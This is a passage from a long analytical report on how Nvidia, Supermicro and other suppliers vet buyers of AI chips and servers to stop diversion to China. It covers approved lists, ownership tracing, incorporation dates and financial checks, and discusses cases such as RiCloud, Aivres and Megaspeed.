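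More than half the customers failed, but that doesn't measure how many were fronts for Chinese buyers, because some may have had missing paperwork or an owner whose own ownership was hard to trace. The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list* points out that an operator in Malaysia or Singapore that has done nothing wrong could lose its place on the list over a shareholder it can't easily explain. The Financial Times did not report how many companies remain on the list, so "more than half" could mean a dozen companies or several hundred.

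Nvidia has not published the criteria for reapplying either, according to The Next Web. This puts a rejected buyer in a weaker position than a company that BIS has refused a licence, because BIS has published its review policy, while the buyer has to guess which of its answers Nvidia disliked.

The Commerce Department provides oversight and political backing, according to the Financial Times's sources, and the list came about under pressure from Washington. The Next Web describes it as a private register that a US-listed company keeps for a government that would rather not write the list itself. CBS News' *Nvidia's board forms export oversight panel after scrutiny over China chip sales* reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's national security and trade compliance teams answer to a new board committee as well as to the chief executive.

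### Terms for cloud companies

A neocloud that passes the review may still face conditions on its purchase. In November 2026 the Financial Times, citing five people familiar with the matter, reported that Nvidia had told cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026), the instruction applies worldwide, but only to new contracts. Nvidia's sales and regional teams gave it verbally, and it does not appear in any official document. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* dates it to the summer, when Nvidia was also cutting its list of Asian buyers.

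Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the reported cap on Chinese business. It told the news agency AFP that longstanding US policy encourages every cloud to "win business everywhere they can", according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, which is somewhat at odds with such a cap.

The rule is unwritten, and a salesperson explaining it by phone may not have said what the 51% measures, which leaves room for argument. Most accounts describe it as a share of services, but TechRadar describes it as a share of revenue. Suppose a cloud company rents out all its chips, 45% of them to Chinese customers who pay 30% more per chip than everyone else. Those customers account for about 52% of its revenue, so the company is within the limit if Nvidia counts chips but breaks it if Nvidia counts revenue.

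Nvidia's cap also differs from BIS's rules, which could mislead a buyer. A company that rented 4,900 of its 10,000 H100s to Chinese customers would meet Nvidia's condition, but it would be providing more than six times the computing power that BIS's November 2026 rule allows without a licence. A small company that rented most of its chips to Chinese start-ups would break Nvidia's condition but could be far below BIS's new threshold. The cap resembles, and may come from, BIS's older position that a data centre needs a licence if a Chinese company uses more than half of it.

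This condition is probably hardest for new cloud companies in Southeast Asia to meet. Chinese technology groups have been the biggest clients of data centres in the region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, and a Singapore-based company told the Financial Times it was difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the United States. To get on Nvidia's approved list, a new company there has to show that it has real customers, and at least half of its business has to come from non-Chinese customers, who are harder to find.

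Bloomberg reported that computing providers in Southeast Asia now have to enrol in Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's system for monitoring chips, including their location, if they want to become Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Enrolment was otherwise voluntary, and Nvidia had not clarified whether existing partners would have to join.

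A later CNBC report, relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, said partners must enrol to keep their status. The Tom's Hardware article doesn't mention Southeast Asia, so either Nvidia widened the requirement within weeks or one of the reports is imprecise. CNBC also reported that Nvidia had been warning buyers that the Remote Access Security Act, the bill Congress has yet to pass, could expose both them and Nvidia to legal risk.

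Both terms apply after delivery, but they may also help screen buyers beforehand. A company that planned to send its servers to China would have to either refuse the tracking and give up partner status, or accept the tracking and risk being caught. A neocloud that refused for honest reasons, such as having customers who don't want a supplier's software on their machines, would look the same as a company that planned to divert its servers.

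### What Supermicro asks of a buyer

After Nvidia approves a young company, it still needs someone to sell it a server. Supermicro's *Global Trade Compliance Policy* (2020) commits Supermicro to comply fully with US export control laws but gives little idea of what such a sale involves. This edition predates the chip controls by two years.

The detail comes from a criminal case. Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, have indicted nine people over the alleged export to China of servers containing Nvidia's B300, one of its most advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, relying on a report in the Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes, gives the indictment's account of how Supermicro's Taiwan subsidiary sold these servers:

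1. The subsidiary sold only to buyers on its approved list.
2. The buyer signed an end-user agreement promising not to re-export the servers or sell them to sanctioned parties, such as customers in China.
3. An order for eight or more servers triggered an on-site inspection, led by representatives of both companies.

The accusations in the indictment are unproven, but this description of the procedure is probably reliable. Supermicro had been giving information to the Taiwanese authorities for several months, according to its letter to customers, *Taiwan Business Update* (2026), so the prosecutors had a good source. It is less clear whether Supermicro's offices elsewhere follow the same three steps.

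Eight servers is a low threshold. The Next Web reported that a B300 server sold for around $1 million in China, close to double the US list price, which implies a list price of a little over $500,000, or about $4 million for eight. The young company's few hundred chips would fill several dozen eight-chip servers, so it could expect a visit.

Nvidia apparently also had a part in these sales. Prosecutors allege that a sales manager at Nvidia Taiwan emailed headquarters to report that an inspection was complete, and so "pushed the quota through". If that is right, headquarters was waiting for this report before releasing chips for a particular order, even though Nvidia had no contract with the buyer. It would also explain how Nvidia can enforce an approved list on companies that buy from other suppliers.

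The buyer in the Taiwan case had passed all three steps, allegedly with help from employees at the sellers. Supermicro had already faced a similar accusation in the United States, where three people associated with the company, including a co-founder, were indicted in March 2026. Supermicro's chief executive, Liang (2026), wrote in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* that the scheme had deceived federal authorities and the company's compliance team. He promised stricter oversight and named Deanna Luna as acting chief compliance officer. Luna had worked on export licensing and trade compliance at Intel and Teledyne, and Supermicro advertised several more compliance jobs at about the same time, according to National Law Review's *Super Micro's Export Control Issues*.

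Two independent directors then led an investigation with outside lawyers and forensic accountants. When it ended in August 2026, Supermicro reported no evidence that its current senior management had known of the alleged scheme or that the company had directly sold controlled products to known restricted parties or locations. It took action against employees in sales, technical support and business development, dismissing some, and adopted the directors' recommendations for its export compliance programme, as Asianet Newsable's *SMCI Clears Senior Management In Export Control Investigation* reported.

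The finding about direct sales is narrower than it may look. Diversion nearly always involves a buyer that is neither restricted nor known to be acting for someone who is, so a server maker could sell only to such buyers and still have supplied Chinese customers through intermediaries. The published findings do not include which checks Supermicro changed, information that would help a buyer or a rival seller.

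### Dell, ASUS and the rest of the industry

Dell's stated position concerns its trading partners more than its final buyers. After the reports of late 2024, Dell told journalists that it required distributors and resellers to follow all applicable rules and export controls, and that it would act against any that didn't, up to ending the relationship, according to Znews. This is a serious threat to a reseller that depends on Dell, but the penalty applies only after someone discovers a breach.

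ASUS, the Taiwanese computer and server maker, has buyers sign an end-user and end-use certification. The form is included in its *Export Control and Sanctions Compliance Appendix*, so customers can read it in advance. For an honest young company, this is slightly more convenient than an approved list whose criteria are unpublished.

Pareekh Jain, a consultant quoted by Business Today, expects AMD, Intel and other AI chip designers to vet customers more strictly. He thinks Nvidia's approach will become the industry standard because the US government won't let its competitors offer buyers an easier route to chips. His reasoning is plausible because a buyer that Nvidia has turned away will try another supplier.

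### When a distributor stands in between

These checks are simplest when the maker sells directly to the company that will run the servers. Often it sells to a distributor instead, so its ordinary customer checks examine the distributor rather than the end user.

A server maker that vets a distributor may find audited accounts, a stock-exchange listing and years of paid invoices. These are strong evidence that the distributor is a real business, but they are no evidence about the company ordering through it, which may have existed for only six months. The server maker ends up relying on the distributor's operating history in place of the buyer's.

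In the reported Taiwan case, a listed distributor placed the order on the buyer's behalf, which "kept Supermicro from ever examining" where the buyer's money came from, according to Tom's Hardware. The buyer still had to win approved status, sign the agreement and show inspectors a site. But the payment check, which would normally have covered the buyer's funds, covered only the distributor, because Supermicro invoiced the distributor and the distributor could pay.

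Supermicro describes the problem as one of control after the sale. In May 2026 it announced that its cooperation with the Taiwanese authorities had led to three arrests and the seizure of 50 servers. It said it had sold the servers to an authorised reseller and that others had then acquired them by deception. Supermicro (2026) maintained that its review of the sale was rigorous and exceeded government requirements, and that the case illustrated the difficulty of resales "beyond direct manufacturer control". In its July letter, it called managing a distribution model with several tiers an industry-wide challenge.

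A maker can't follow every server through every resale, but before the first sale it can refuse to ship until it knows who the end user is and who is paying. If the indictment's account is right, Supermicro knew the name of the declared end user in Taiwan but not where its money came from.

The distributor largely decides what it does with its own buyer. Companies pass some of the duty to the next company through clauses. Ingram Micro, a large distributor, requires customers that resell its products to companies that may export them to tell those companies about the restrictions, under its *Trade Compliance and Export Requirements*. In its *Export Compliance Policy*, the reseller Uvation asks buyers to acknowledge that the limits cover Nvidia's A100, H100 and several other chips, and that a change of end user or end use within one country counts as a transfer under the US rules.

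Like the warning that BIS recommends, these clauses make it harder for a buyer to plead ignorance, and a reseller can sue or cut off a customer that breaks them. But they don't give the maker information about the buyer. To find out whether the buyer is a real business, the maker needs to know about its contracts, its bankers and its owners. The distributor may have some of this information but has a commercial reason to withhold it, because a maker that knows the distributor's customers could sell to them directly.

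A buyer can also go unexamined when the maker and the distributor split the checks. The maker may assume that the distributor has examined the buyer, while the distributor assumes that the maker's inspection will settle any doubts. Both can then approve the sale in good faith though no one has reviewed the whole order.

Nvidia's field visits partly address this, because its staff go straight to the data centre and the end users instead of relying on the companies in between. But the visits take time and money, and the reports describe them in only three countries.

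### Do approved lists favour established companies?

The usual complaint about these procedures is that large companies will pass them more easily than new ones, regardless of how honest they are. Besides the delays Devroop Dhar warned of, smaller companies may find it harder to document their ownership, customers and intended workloads, according to Business Today, while large enterprises typically already have legal, compliance and procurement teams. Jain told the magazine that Indian cloud providers would have to assign compliance, legal and operational staff specifically to get through Nvidia's vetting.

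The Next Web argues that cutting off so many buyers sends business to anyone who can supply comparable computing without the paperwork, increasingly Chinese chipmakers. If so, cutting off honest neoclouds would cost American suppliers sales without keeping any chips out of China.

Business Today argues that most lawful buyers will still get their chips, only more slowly. Soumen Mandal of the research firm Counterpoint told the magazine that Nvidia already works in India with newer cloud providers such as Yotta and E2E Networks and with start-ups such as Sarvam. Nvidia evidently doesn't require a long business history everywhere. But the reported vetting did not focus on India, and Mandal explained that Nvidia sees the country as a growth market rather than an export-control risk. A start-up in Kuala Lumpur therefore can't count on the same treatment.

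A minimum age or a requirement for several years of audited revenue would exclude every new company, honest or not. A young company that is really trading can more easily pass site visits, contract checks and interviews with users, all within months of opening. These checks take up its staff's time but don't require years of history. Based on what has been reported, Nvidia's review leans towards this kind of evidence, which weakens the complaint about age but not the one about paperwork.

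A buyer's long record also gives the seller little protection. The distributor in the Taiwan case was listed on a stock exchange, and Megaspeed had become Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia before Nvidia put it on the "no sell" list. A seller that questioned only newcomers would not have examined either company closely.

The best test of the reply would be Nvidia's figures on how many of the companies it dropped have since returned to the list, how long they took, and how old they were. If most of the honest neoclouds returned within a few months, the list has mainly delayed them, but if mostly larger companies returned, the critics are at least partly right.

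## Checking the incorporation date and the owners

A seller can usually look up when a buyer was incorporated, and often who its registered owners are, without asking the buyer for anything. These are the first two checks BIS recommends in its May 2025 guidance. Even a small reseller can do them, but a dishonest buyer can easily prepare for them.

### Looking up a company's age

Sellers usually start with a registry extract, a summary of a company's record that the government's company register issues. In Singapore a seller can buy one online for a few dollars. It gives the incorporation date, the registered address, the directors and shareholders, the declared line of business and any former names. The seller should get it directly from the register, since a copy from the buyer may be old or altered.

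BIS also suggests asking new customers for a business licence, which is more useful in some countries than in others. A Chinese licence gives the company's date of establishment, registration number and legal representative, much like a short register extract. An American one may be only a city's permit to trade at a certain address, and a long-established company gets a new one when it moves. In any country, a licence is mostly useful for comparing with the register. If the names or addresses differ, the seller can ask the buyer why.

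A company's filing history lists the documents it has submitted, such as accounts, annual returns and changes of director. Companies House, the British register, publishes these histories for free. If a company registered in 2015, filed almost nothing for nine years, and then in 2024 replaced its directors, moved office and raised new capital, the business is about two years old despite its 2015 incorporation date.

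Former names matter because sellers screen customers against US restricted-party lists by name. CoreWeave's former name, Atlantic Crypto, is harmless. But Aivres Systems, a server maker in California, used to be called Inspur Systems, and Inspur is a Chinese group on the Entity List.

### Why the cut-off is October 2022

The cut-off for the incorporation date is the month the chip controls began. In August 2025, US authorities arrested two people in California and accused them of exporting chips, including Nvidia's H100, to China without licences. Investigators found that the pair's company, ALX Solutions, had started soon after the controls came in. Companies in Hong Kong and China allegedly paid ALX, while the customers to which it officially shipped did not, according to Mezha's *У США заарештували двох громадян Китаю за контрабанду найсучасніших ШІ-чипів NVIDIA*, which relays a CNBC report.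 If the allegations are true, a supplier that noticed the date would have had a reason to ask who ALX's customers were. The payments were a much better clue, but they went to ALX, so its suppliers couldn't see them.

The cut-off date stays fixed while the industry grows, so each year a larger share of honest buyers will have been founded after it, and the date will distinguish them less well from front companies. When BIS issued its guidance, the oldest companies founded after the cut-off were about two and a half years old. By December 2026 they were four years old and could have several years of audited accounts.

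Sellers can also compare incorporation dates with the date of the November 2026 rule, which exempts some American-owned buyers. If a buyer's American parent was formed in December 2026, the parent's incorporation date probably deserves more attention than the buyer's own.

### Sound new companies and changed old ones

Many new companies belong to older businesses. Lenders often want a separate company to own the servers that secure a loan, so an established cloud provider may place an order through a subsidiary that is a few weeks old. The parent's incorporation date is then the useful one, and the seller has to trace the subsidiary's owners to find it.

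An old company may have changed owners or moved into a new line of business. Republic World's *Nvidia's Chips Reaching China?*, an account of a CBS News investigation, describes a Taiwanese whisky importer that entered the AI data centre business in 2026. Its incorporation date would not show how recently it made that change. BIS covers part of this problem with its red flag for customers whose chip imports rose sharply after October 2022, but a company that had never imported chips has no earlier import figures for comparison.

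### What the date is worth in numbers

The strength of the age test depends on how much more common new companies are among diverters than among honest buyers. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the figures here are made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

Suppose 1,000 companies apply to buy servers, and 50 of them (5%) intend to divert the chips. Suppose also that 80% of the diverters and 50% of the honest buyers were incorporated after October 2022. The new companies would then include 40 diverters and 475 honest buyers, so the chance that a new company is a diverter would be 40 out of 515, or about 8%.

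A recent incorporation date raises the estimated chance that a buyer is a diverter from 5% to 8%, because diverters are only 1.6 times as likely as honest buyers to be new companies. A seller that refused every new company would stop 40 of the 50 diverters, but it would also turn away 475 honest buyers, half of them all.

A second sign is that the seller can find no data centre able to run the servers. Suppose this is true of 60% of the diverters and 5% of the honest buyers, and that within each group it is unrelated to the company's age.

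| Type of company | Diverters | Honest buyers | Chance that such a company is a diverter |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, no suitable site | 24 | 24 | About 50% |
| New, suitable site | 16 | 451 | About 3% |
| Old, no suitable site | 6 | 24 | About 20% |
| Old, suitable site | 4 | 451 | About 1% |

Being new and having no site together raise the chance that a buyer is a diverter from 5% to 50%. Having no site would raise it to about 39% on its own, because diverters are twelve times as likely as honest buyers to lack one. An old company with no site is about six times as risky as a new company with one, so a seller that questions only new companies is relying on the weaker sign.

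The 50% figure assumes that a buyer's age is unrelated to whether it has a site. Among honest buyers the two are probably related, because a young neocloud is more likely than an old one to still be waiting for its building. If 15% of the new honest buyers had no site instead of 5%, there would be about 71 of them beside the 24 diverters, and the chance that a new buyer without a site is a diverter would fall to 25%.

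The result also depends on the starting share of diverters among applicants. If that share were only 1%, a new company's chance of being a diverter would be 1.6%, and the missing site would raise it to about 16%.

Even if 50% of the companies flagged by these checks were not real businesses, half the companies that a seller refused would be honest. It makes more sense to ask for further evidence, such as the lease or the power contract, which a neocloud waiting for its building should be able to produce.

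If sellers rely heavily on the incorporation date, front companies have a reason to look older. Once only half of the diverters were new, the date would not help sellers tell them from honest buyers. A working data centre is harder to acquire than an old registration.

### RiCloud AI

CBS News reported on 25 November 2026 that RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose, California, had become an Nvidia partner by December 2025, about ten weeks after its incorporation. It later became a preferred cloud partner, according to Republic World. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings, is based in Shenzhen and listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

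The US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing. Nvidia did not answer CBS's questions about the checks it made before it accepted the company.

RiCloud was incorporated about three years after the cut-off, so the age test would have raised a red flag. But its parent, Yuxing, is a listed company, and if Nvidia judged RiCloud by Yuxing's record, the ten weeks matter much less. The difficulty is that this record belongs to a company in Shenzhen.

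A seller could probably have found Yuxing easily. Companies listed in Hong Kong have to name their principal subsidiaries in their annual reports, but a subsidiary formed in the autumn would normally first appear in a report published the next year, by which time RiCloud was already a partner. In December 2025, asking RiCloud for its share register would have been more reliable, and Nvidia may have done so.

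Even if Nvidia knew that RiCloud had a Chinese parent, the law would not have stopped the sale. The rule on Chinese-owned buyers applies to exports and to movements of chips abroad, not to a sale between two companies in California. RiCloud could therefore buy servers for a data centre in San Jose without a licence, but it would need one to send the same servers to its own site in Singapore, because its parent is in China. For a supplier, the parent's location is mostly a reason to ask where the servers will be installed and who will use them.

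CBS also looked into the people who run Yuxing. The chief executive has a degree in national defence mobilisation from a college run by the Chinese military. The chairman used to lead Global Switch, a data-centre operator that Australia's Department of Defence dropped in June 2024 over national security concerns. Neither fact would produce a match on a US restricted-party list, and IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners With Access to Its Most Advanced* points out that the Australian decision does not establish wrongdoing by Yuxing or RiCloud. The rules give sellers little guidance on how much weight to give directors' biographies.

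Five days after the CBS report, Nvidia announced a new chief compliance officer post and a national security team led by a vice president for global intelligence. The team's work will include assessing customers' security risks, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Nvidia will also require neoclouds outside the United States to use its tracking system, Fleet Intelligence. That requirement covers RiCloud if Nvidia goes by the ultimate parent, but not if it goes by the place of incorporation.

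### How a seller finds the ultimate parent

A seller traces ownership upward from the shareholders listed in the buyer's registry extract. It looks up each corporate shareholder in the register where that company is incorporated, and repeats this until it reaches a person, a government or a company with no controlling owner. It then finds out where the top company has its headquarters, because the export rule depends on that location.

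A company's headquarters may be far from its registered office. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company, is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, though its name doesn't show this, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Alibaba's listed parent is incorporated in the Cayman Islands and run from Hangzhou. A clerk who checked only the registered office of each owner would end at the Cayman Islands and might miss the link to China. The US government put Apex on its blacklist on 23 November 2026 over possible diversion, and Alibaba disputes the decision.

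A seller can also stop tracing a buyer's owners too early. In November 2025, Nvidia began sorting sales in its accounts by where customers have their headquarters instead of where it bills them. The change reclassified another $7.9 billion of 2024 sales as sales to companies headquartered in China, according to Outlook India. Yet Nvidia still counts sales to RiCloud in San Jose as American, apparently regardless of its parent company in Shenzhen. That may be fine for accounts, but an export check has to trace ownership at least as far as the parent company.

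A seller that relies on ownership percentages can miss who controls a buyer. Suppose a Chinese group owns 60% of one company, which owns 60% of a second, which owns 60% of the buyer. The group controls the buyer because it can outvote the other owners at each step, but its share of the buyer's profits is 60% of 60% of 60%, or about 22%. A seller that multiplied the shares and applied the 25% threshold that banks use would leave the group off its chart. BIS's guidance gives no percentage, so the seller does better to ask at each step who can appoint the directors.

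Company registers differ in how much they disclose about owners. Singapore's lists a private company's shareholders. California's lists a corporation's officers and directors but not its shareholders, and Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, publishes even less. The British Virgin Islands doesn't open its shareholder records to the general public. Even a register that lists shareholders shows only the legal owners, who may hold the shares on behalf of someone else.

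The seller can then ask the buyer for an ownership chart signed by a director, along with the share registers that support it. It can also look for indirect evidence of ownership.

| Evidence | What it may reveal | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Former names | A group the company used to belong to | Companies also change names for marketing reasons |
| A listed company's reports | Subsidiaries that the buyer didn't mention | The list may be a year old and leave out small holdings |
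| Directors and legal representatives | The same people running two companies | Names coincide, and some professional directors serve many unrelated companies |
| Patents | Inventors who worked for another company | Engineers change jobs |
| Addresses and websites | Shared premises or staff | Thousands of companies may register at one address |
| Customs and procurement records | Who supplies the company and who buys from it | Descriptions are often thin |

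Specialist firms sell research on who owns a company. WireScreen (2026), a data company, combined Chinese procurement records with ownership data to examine the suppliers behind 54 purchases of advanced AI hardware. Such research can be inconclusive. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates smuggling through public records, mapped the owners of Megaspeed, which grew out of a Chinese gaming company, but could conclude only that they "may have ties" to China. A reseller with one compliance officer is unlikely to do better, and it would have to check every applicant, while C4ADS chose a company already under suspicion.

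### Aivres, formerly Inspur

The seller had little to uncover about who owned Aivres. Inspur is one of the world's largest server makers, and Shandong province owns most of it. The US government put Inspur Group on the Entity List in March 2023, alleging that it had sought American technology to build military supercomputers. Soon afterwards, the sign outside Inspur's Silicon Valley office changed to Aivres, according to *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips*, a New York Times investigation carried in The Indian Express.

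Aivres has never been on the list, which applies to the names and addresses that the government specifies. Within days of being listed, Inspur registered its main business at a building down the road. When a Times reporter went there in 2026, a security guard said that Inspur had an office in the building but was really based at the industrial park nearby. American companies such as Intel had been selling to an Inspur subsidiary that the 2023 order didn't cover. In 2025 the government added some of Inspur's subsidiaries, but not Aivres.

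A seller that checked the name "Aivres" against the Entity List would have correctly found no match, but the company's former name would have led the seller to Inspur.

Published accounts of Aivres's ownership differ somewhat. IBTimes UK reported that court filings describe it as an indirect subsidiary of IEIT Systems, part of the Inspur group. IEIT Systems is the English name of a listed company formerly called Inspur Electronic Information Industry. A Chinese financial columnist quoted by Asia Times said that the listed company counted Aivres as a unit in a 2023 interim report, and that Aivres later became its sister company. The Wall Street Journal described Aivres's parent as one-third owned by Inspur, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*.

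Some of these differences probably arise because groups move subsidiaries around and old documents stay in circulation. A seller that checked only in 2023 would have an outdated ownership chart by now. The differences hardly matter for export purposes, since every version leads to a company headquartered in China.

Nvidia must have known about the connection, since it listed Aivres as an "elite" partner and Aivres sponsored its annual conference in San Jose. As an American company, Aivres could buy restricted chips in the United States without a licence, build them into servers and sell the servers abroad. Between April 2024 and February 2026 it exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, including more than $3 billion of computers and equipment with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, according to the Times's analysis of trade records. The equipment went to data centres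 and technology firms that serve Alibaba and ByteDance, among others. IBTimes UK notes that the records do not establish that anyone illegally transferred chips to China.

The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought 32 server racks from Aivres for about $100 million. The racks held about 2,300 Blackwell chips, and Aivres had helped Indosat sign up a Shanghai AI start-up as a client before the sale. Lawyers told the Wall Street Journal that the arrangement complied with the rules as they stood in 2025. As the seller, Aivres was responsible for checking Indosat, even though Aivres's own ownership raised questions.

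Nvidia told the Journal in November 2025 that its compliance team evaluates partners before they receive its products. Its position had changed by 1 December 2026, when AsiaOne carried a Reuters report in which Nvidia said it was completing its due diligence on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it.

It is odd to be completing due diligence on a company that has been buying for years. Nvidia may have checked Aivres earlier, found that the law permitted the sales, and checked again when the politics changed. By September, federal officials had also begun looking into Aivres's business, though the Times couldn't establish how far they had got. Whether or not Nvidia checked earlier, the ownership question was answered in 2023, and nobody had to act on the answer for more than three years.

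### Two licensed companies with empty offices

When a sale needs a licence, government officials also check the buyer. They have powers and access to intelligence that resellers lack, but their results in 2026 were not obviously better than the resellers'.

The US government has approved around two dozen companies under its case-by-case policy for H200 sales to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips have empty*. Most of the companies it lists are well known, such as Alibaba, Tencent and BYD. Two unfamiliar ones, New Matrix and Maginfra, have approval to assemble the chips into servers for other customers, but it is unclear who those customers are.

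New Matrix was 17 months old in November 2026, so it can't have been much more than a year old when the Commerce Department cleared it. Its registered address was then a compound outside Beijing where thousands of companies are registered on paper. It later moved its registration to an office in an industrial park. The New York Times found the office empty, with wires hanging from the ceiling. The company wasn't listed in the building's directory, and the property managers had no record of it (*Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms*, republished in The Business Times, 2026). New Matrix's website named no staff and gave no company history.

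The Times traced New Matrix's owners with WireScreen's data. Two of the main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Li Bin and to Wise Road, the Chinese private equity firm he founded, which the US put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts who examined the records believed New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road's fund, but the Times did not report any document that shows who controls the company.

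These links are easy to get wrong. The Tom's Hardware summary calls Li the founder of New Matrix, while the original article calls him the founder of Wise Road. A seller that relied on the summary would have copied the error into its customer file.

Maginfra also dates from 2025. A Times reporter who visited its listed address in September 2026 found a small locked room with a few chairs and empty desks. Workers on the floor had never seen anyone use it. On paper Maginfra has no direct link to Inspur, so the Times and its analysts pieced one together from other evidence:

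- The legal representative of its parent company has held posts at companies affiliated with Inspur's subsidiaries or investment partners.
- Many of its patents came from inventors who have worked for Inspur.
- Its website closely resembles Inspur's.
- Its address is down the street from Inspur's headquarters.

Each of these could have an innocent explanation. Inspur employs a huge number of server engineers, and an honest start-up on the same street would probably hire some of them and patent what they invented. The copied look of a website is harder to explain that way. All four signs together are much stronger evidence than any one alone, provided that they are independent. Former Inspur staff might account for both the patents and the website, in which case there are fewer than four independent signs.

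Unlike New Matrix, Maginfra has plenty of evidence of trade. It imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia in six months, including over 1,500 at prices consistent with advanced AI machines, though the customs entries don't list the chips inside. In November 2025 it agreed to sell $165 million of computing equipment to a division of a state-owned Chinese bank. Maginfra is therefore a real business judging by its operating history, and the empty room shows only that it operates elsewhere, but it is still unclear who owns it.

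Officials may have missed all this, or they may have known and approved the companies anyway. Six current and former officials told the Times that the Commerce Department had become reluctant to pursue cases involving China or Nvidia. By September 2026 it had gone ten months without adding a company to the Entity List, the longest gap in 18 years. If they are right, better research would not have changed the decisions. The department may also have had information about the two companies that reporters didn't. The stakes were fairly small, because H200 shipments to customers in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July.

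The reason makes little practical difference to a supplier. A licence determines whether the supplier may ship to New Matrix on the stated terms, but the supplier still has to find out for itself whether anyone works there.

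## Checking revenue, funding and the seller's own accounts

No AI chip supplier or server maker appears to state publicly that it examines a new buyer's accounts or how the buyer books its revenue. Nvidia comes closest, since its staff reportedly verify customers' contracts before adding those customers to the approved list for Asia, but no report of those reviews mentions accounts. Prosecutors in Taiwan described three steps at Supermicro's subsidiary there, and none involves the buyer's finances. IBTimes UK's *'Does Not Intend to Reinstate'* lists the measures Nvidia took in November 2026, including a chief compliance officer and location tracking for neoclouds, but no review of buyers' books.

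Suppliers may do more checks than they publish. A credit department ordinarily asks a new customer for its financial accounts before letting it pay later, and Nvidia and Supermicro presumably do the same. But a buyer that pays in advance needs no credit, so the credit department has no reason to ask. In a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Nvidia whether its board's audit committee had evaluated the company's customer checks since the Supermicro indictment. She wrote that it was unclear whether the public allegations had led to any scrutiny by the board.

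### What a check of the buyer's finances would cover

A supplier could borrow its method from lenders, who compare documents that different people prepared for different purposes.

| Document | What the seller compares it with | An innocent reason for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Audited accounts | The servers the buyer has already received | Another company in the group owns them |
| Signed customer contracts | Revenue booked so far | The service hasn't started |
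| Tax filings | Revenue in the accounts | The two cover different periods |
| Bank reference | The size of the order | The buyer has only just raised the money |
| Source of funds | The buyer's named customers, investors and lenders | A customer has paid for its computing in advance |

Audited accounts, which an outside accountant has tested, are most useful for a second order, when a finance department can use them to look for signs of diversion without visiting the buyer. A company that rents out chips keeps its servers, so they appear on its balance sheet as equipment and lose value every year. A company that resells servers records them as stock and then as a cost of sales. If a buyer took delivery of $50 million of servers last year, supposedly to run a cloud, but its accounts show $4 million of equipment, the seller should ask where the rest went.

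The way a buyer books revenue also helps show whether it rents out machines or resells them. Rental income builds up month by month as customers use the machines, while a company usually books the sale of a server all at once. A self-described cloud company whose revenue comes mostly from one-off sales of goods is really a reseller, so the seller needs the name of the next customer. Revenue can also overstate a buyer's size. A company that controls goods before selling them books the whole price, but one that only arranges a sale should book just its commission. A small agent that wrongly books the whole price can therefore look like a large trader.

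Honest companies can have signed contracts that don't yet show up in their revenue. In August 2026, Bitdeer AI (2026), a Singapore-based neocloud and preferred Nvidia partner, announced a five-year customer commitment worth about $400 million for half the capacity of a site in Malaysia. It expects no revenue from the contract until 2027. That delay would explain a $400 million gap between its contracts and its 2026 accounts, and anyone could check the explanation by seeing whether the site opened on time.

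The number of chips a company has also limits its rental revenue. A company with 1,000 chips that charges $2 an hour for each can earn at most about $17.5 million a year. If it reports $40 million, it is renting capacity from someone else or earning the money in another way.

A seller should ask for the accounts of the whole group, because contracts between sister companies cancel out in them. Megaspeed's internal records include about $300 million of cloud-service agreements between its own Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), which carried a Reuters investigation. A supplier that dealt only with the Malaysian subsidiary could have mistaken the Singapore one for a large outside customer. Reuters put the total in the records at $13.3 billion, but this includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping deals,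 so it does not measure revenue.

Tax filings are useful because a company that inflates its sales to impress a supplier has to either pay tax on the invented part or report a different figure to the tax authority. American lenders often get a borrower's permission to fetch its tax records directly from the Internal Revenue Service, so the borrower can't alter them. A bank reference is weaker evidence. The bank confirms that the account exists, how long the customer has held it and roughly what balance it keeps, in language that commits the bank to very little.

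None of this helps much with a newly founded company, which may be a year or more from its first audited accounts and may have no profits to pay tax on. The most useful question for such a buyer is where its money comes from, because a company that can pay for servers must have a source of funds.

### Who paid the buyer

A transfer from an account in the buyer's own name shows only who made the last payment. The seller also has to trace the money back at least one more step by asking who paid the buyer, a check that BIS's 2025 guidance to chip sellers leaves out.

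Megaspeed's records suggest what that question might turn up. Two entries from March 2025 describe refundable deposits from Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both work out at about $3.45 million a unit. In July 2025 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary listed an order for 249 Blackwell modules from Aivres, the California server maker with ownership links to Inspur, for $804 million, plus $136 million of related components. That is about $3.2 million a module, or $3.8 million with the components. If the units are comparable, Apex's deposits roughly equaled the price of the machines.

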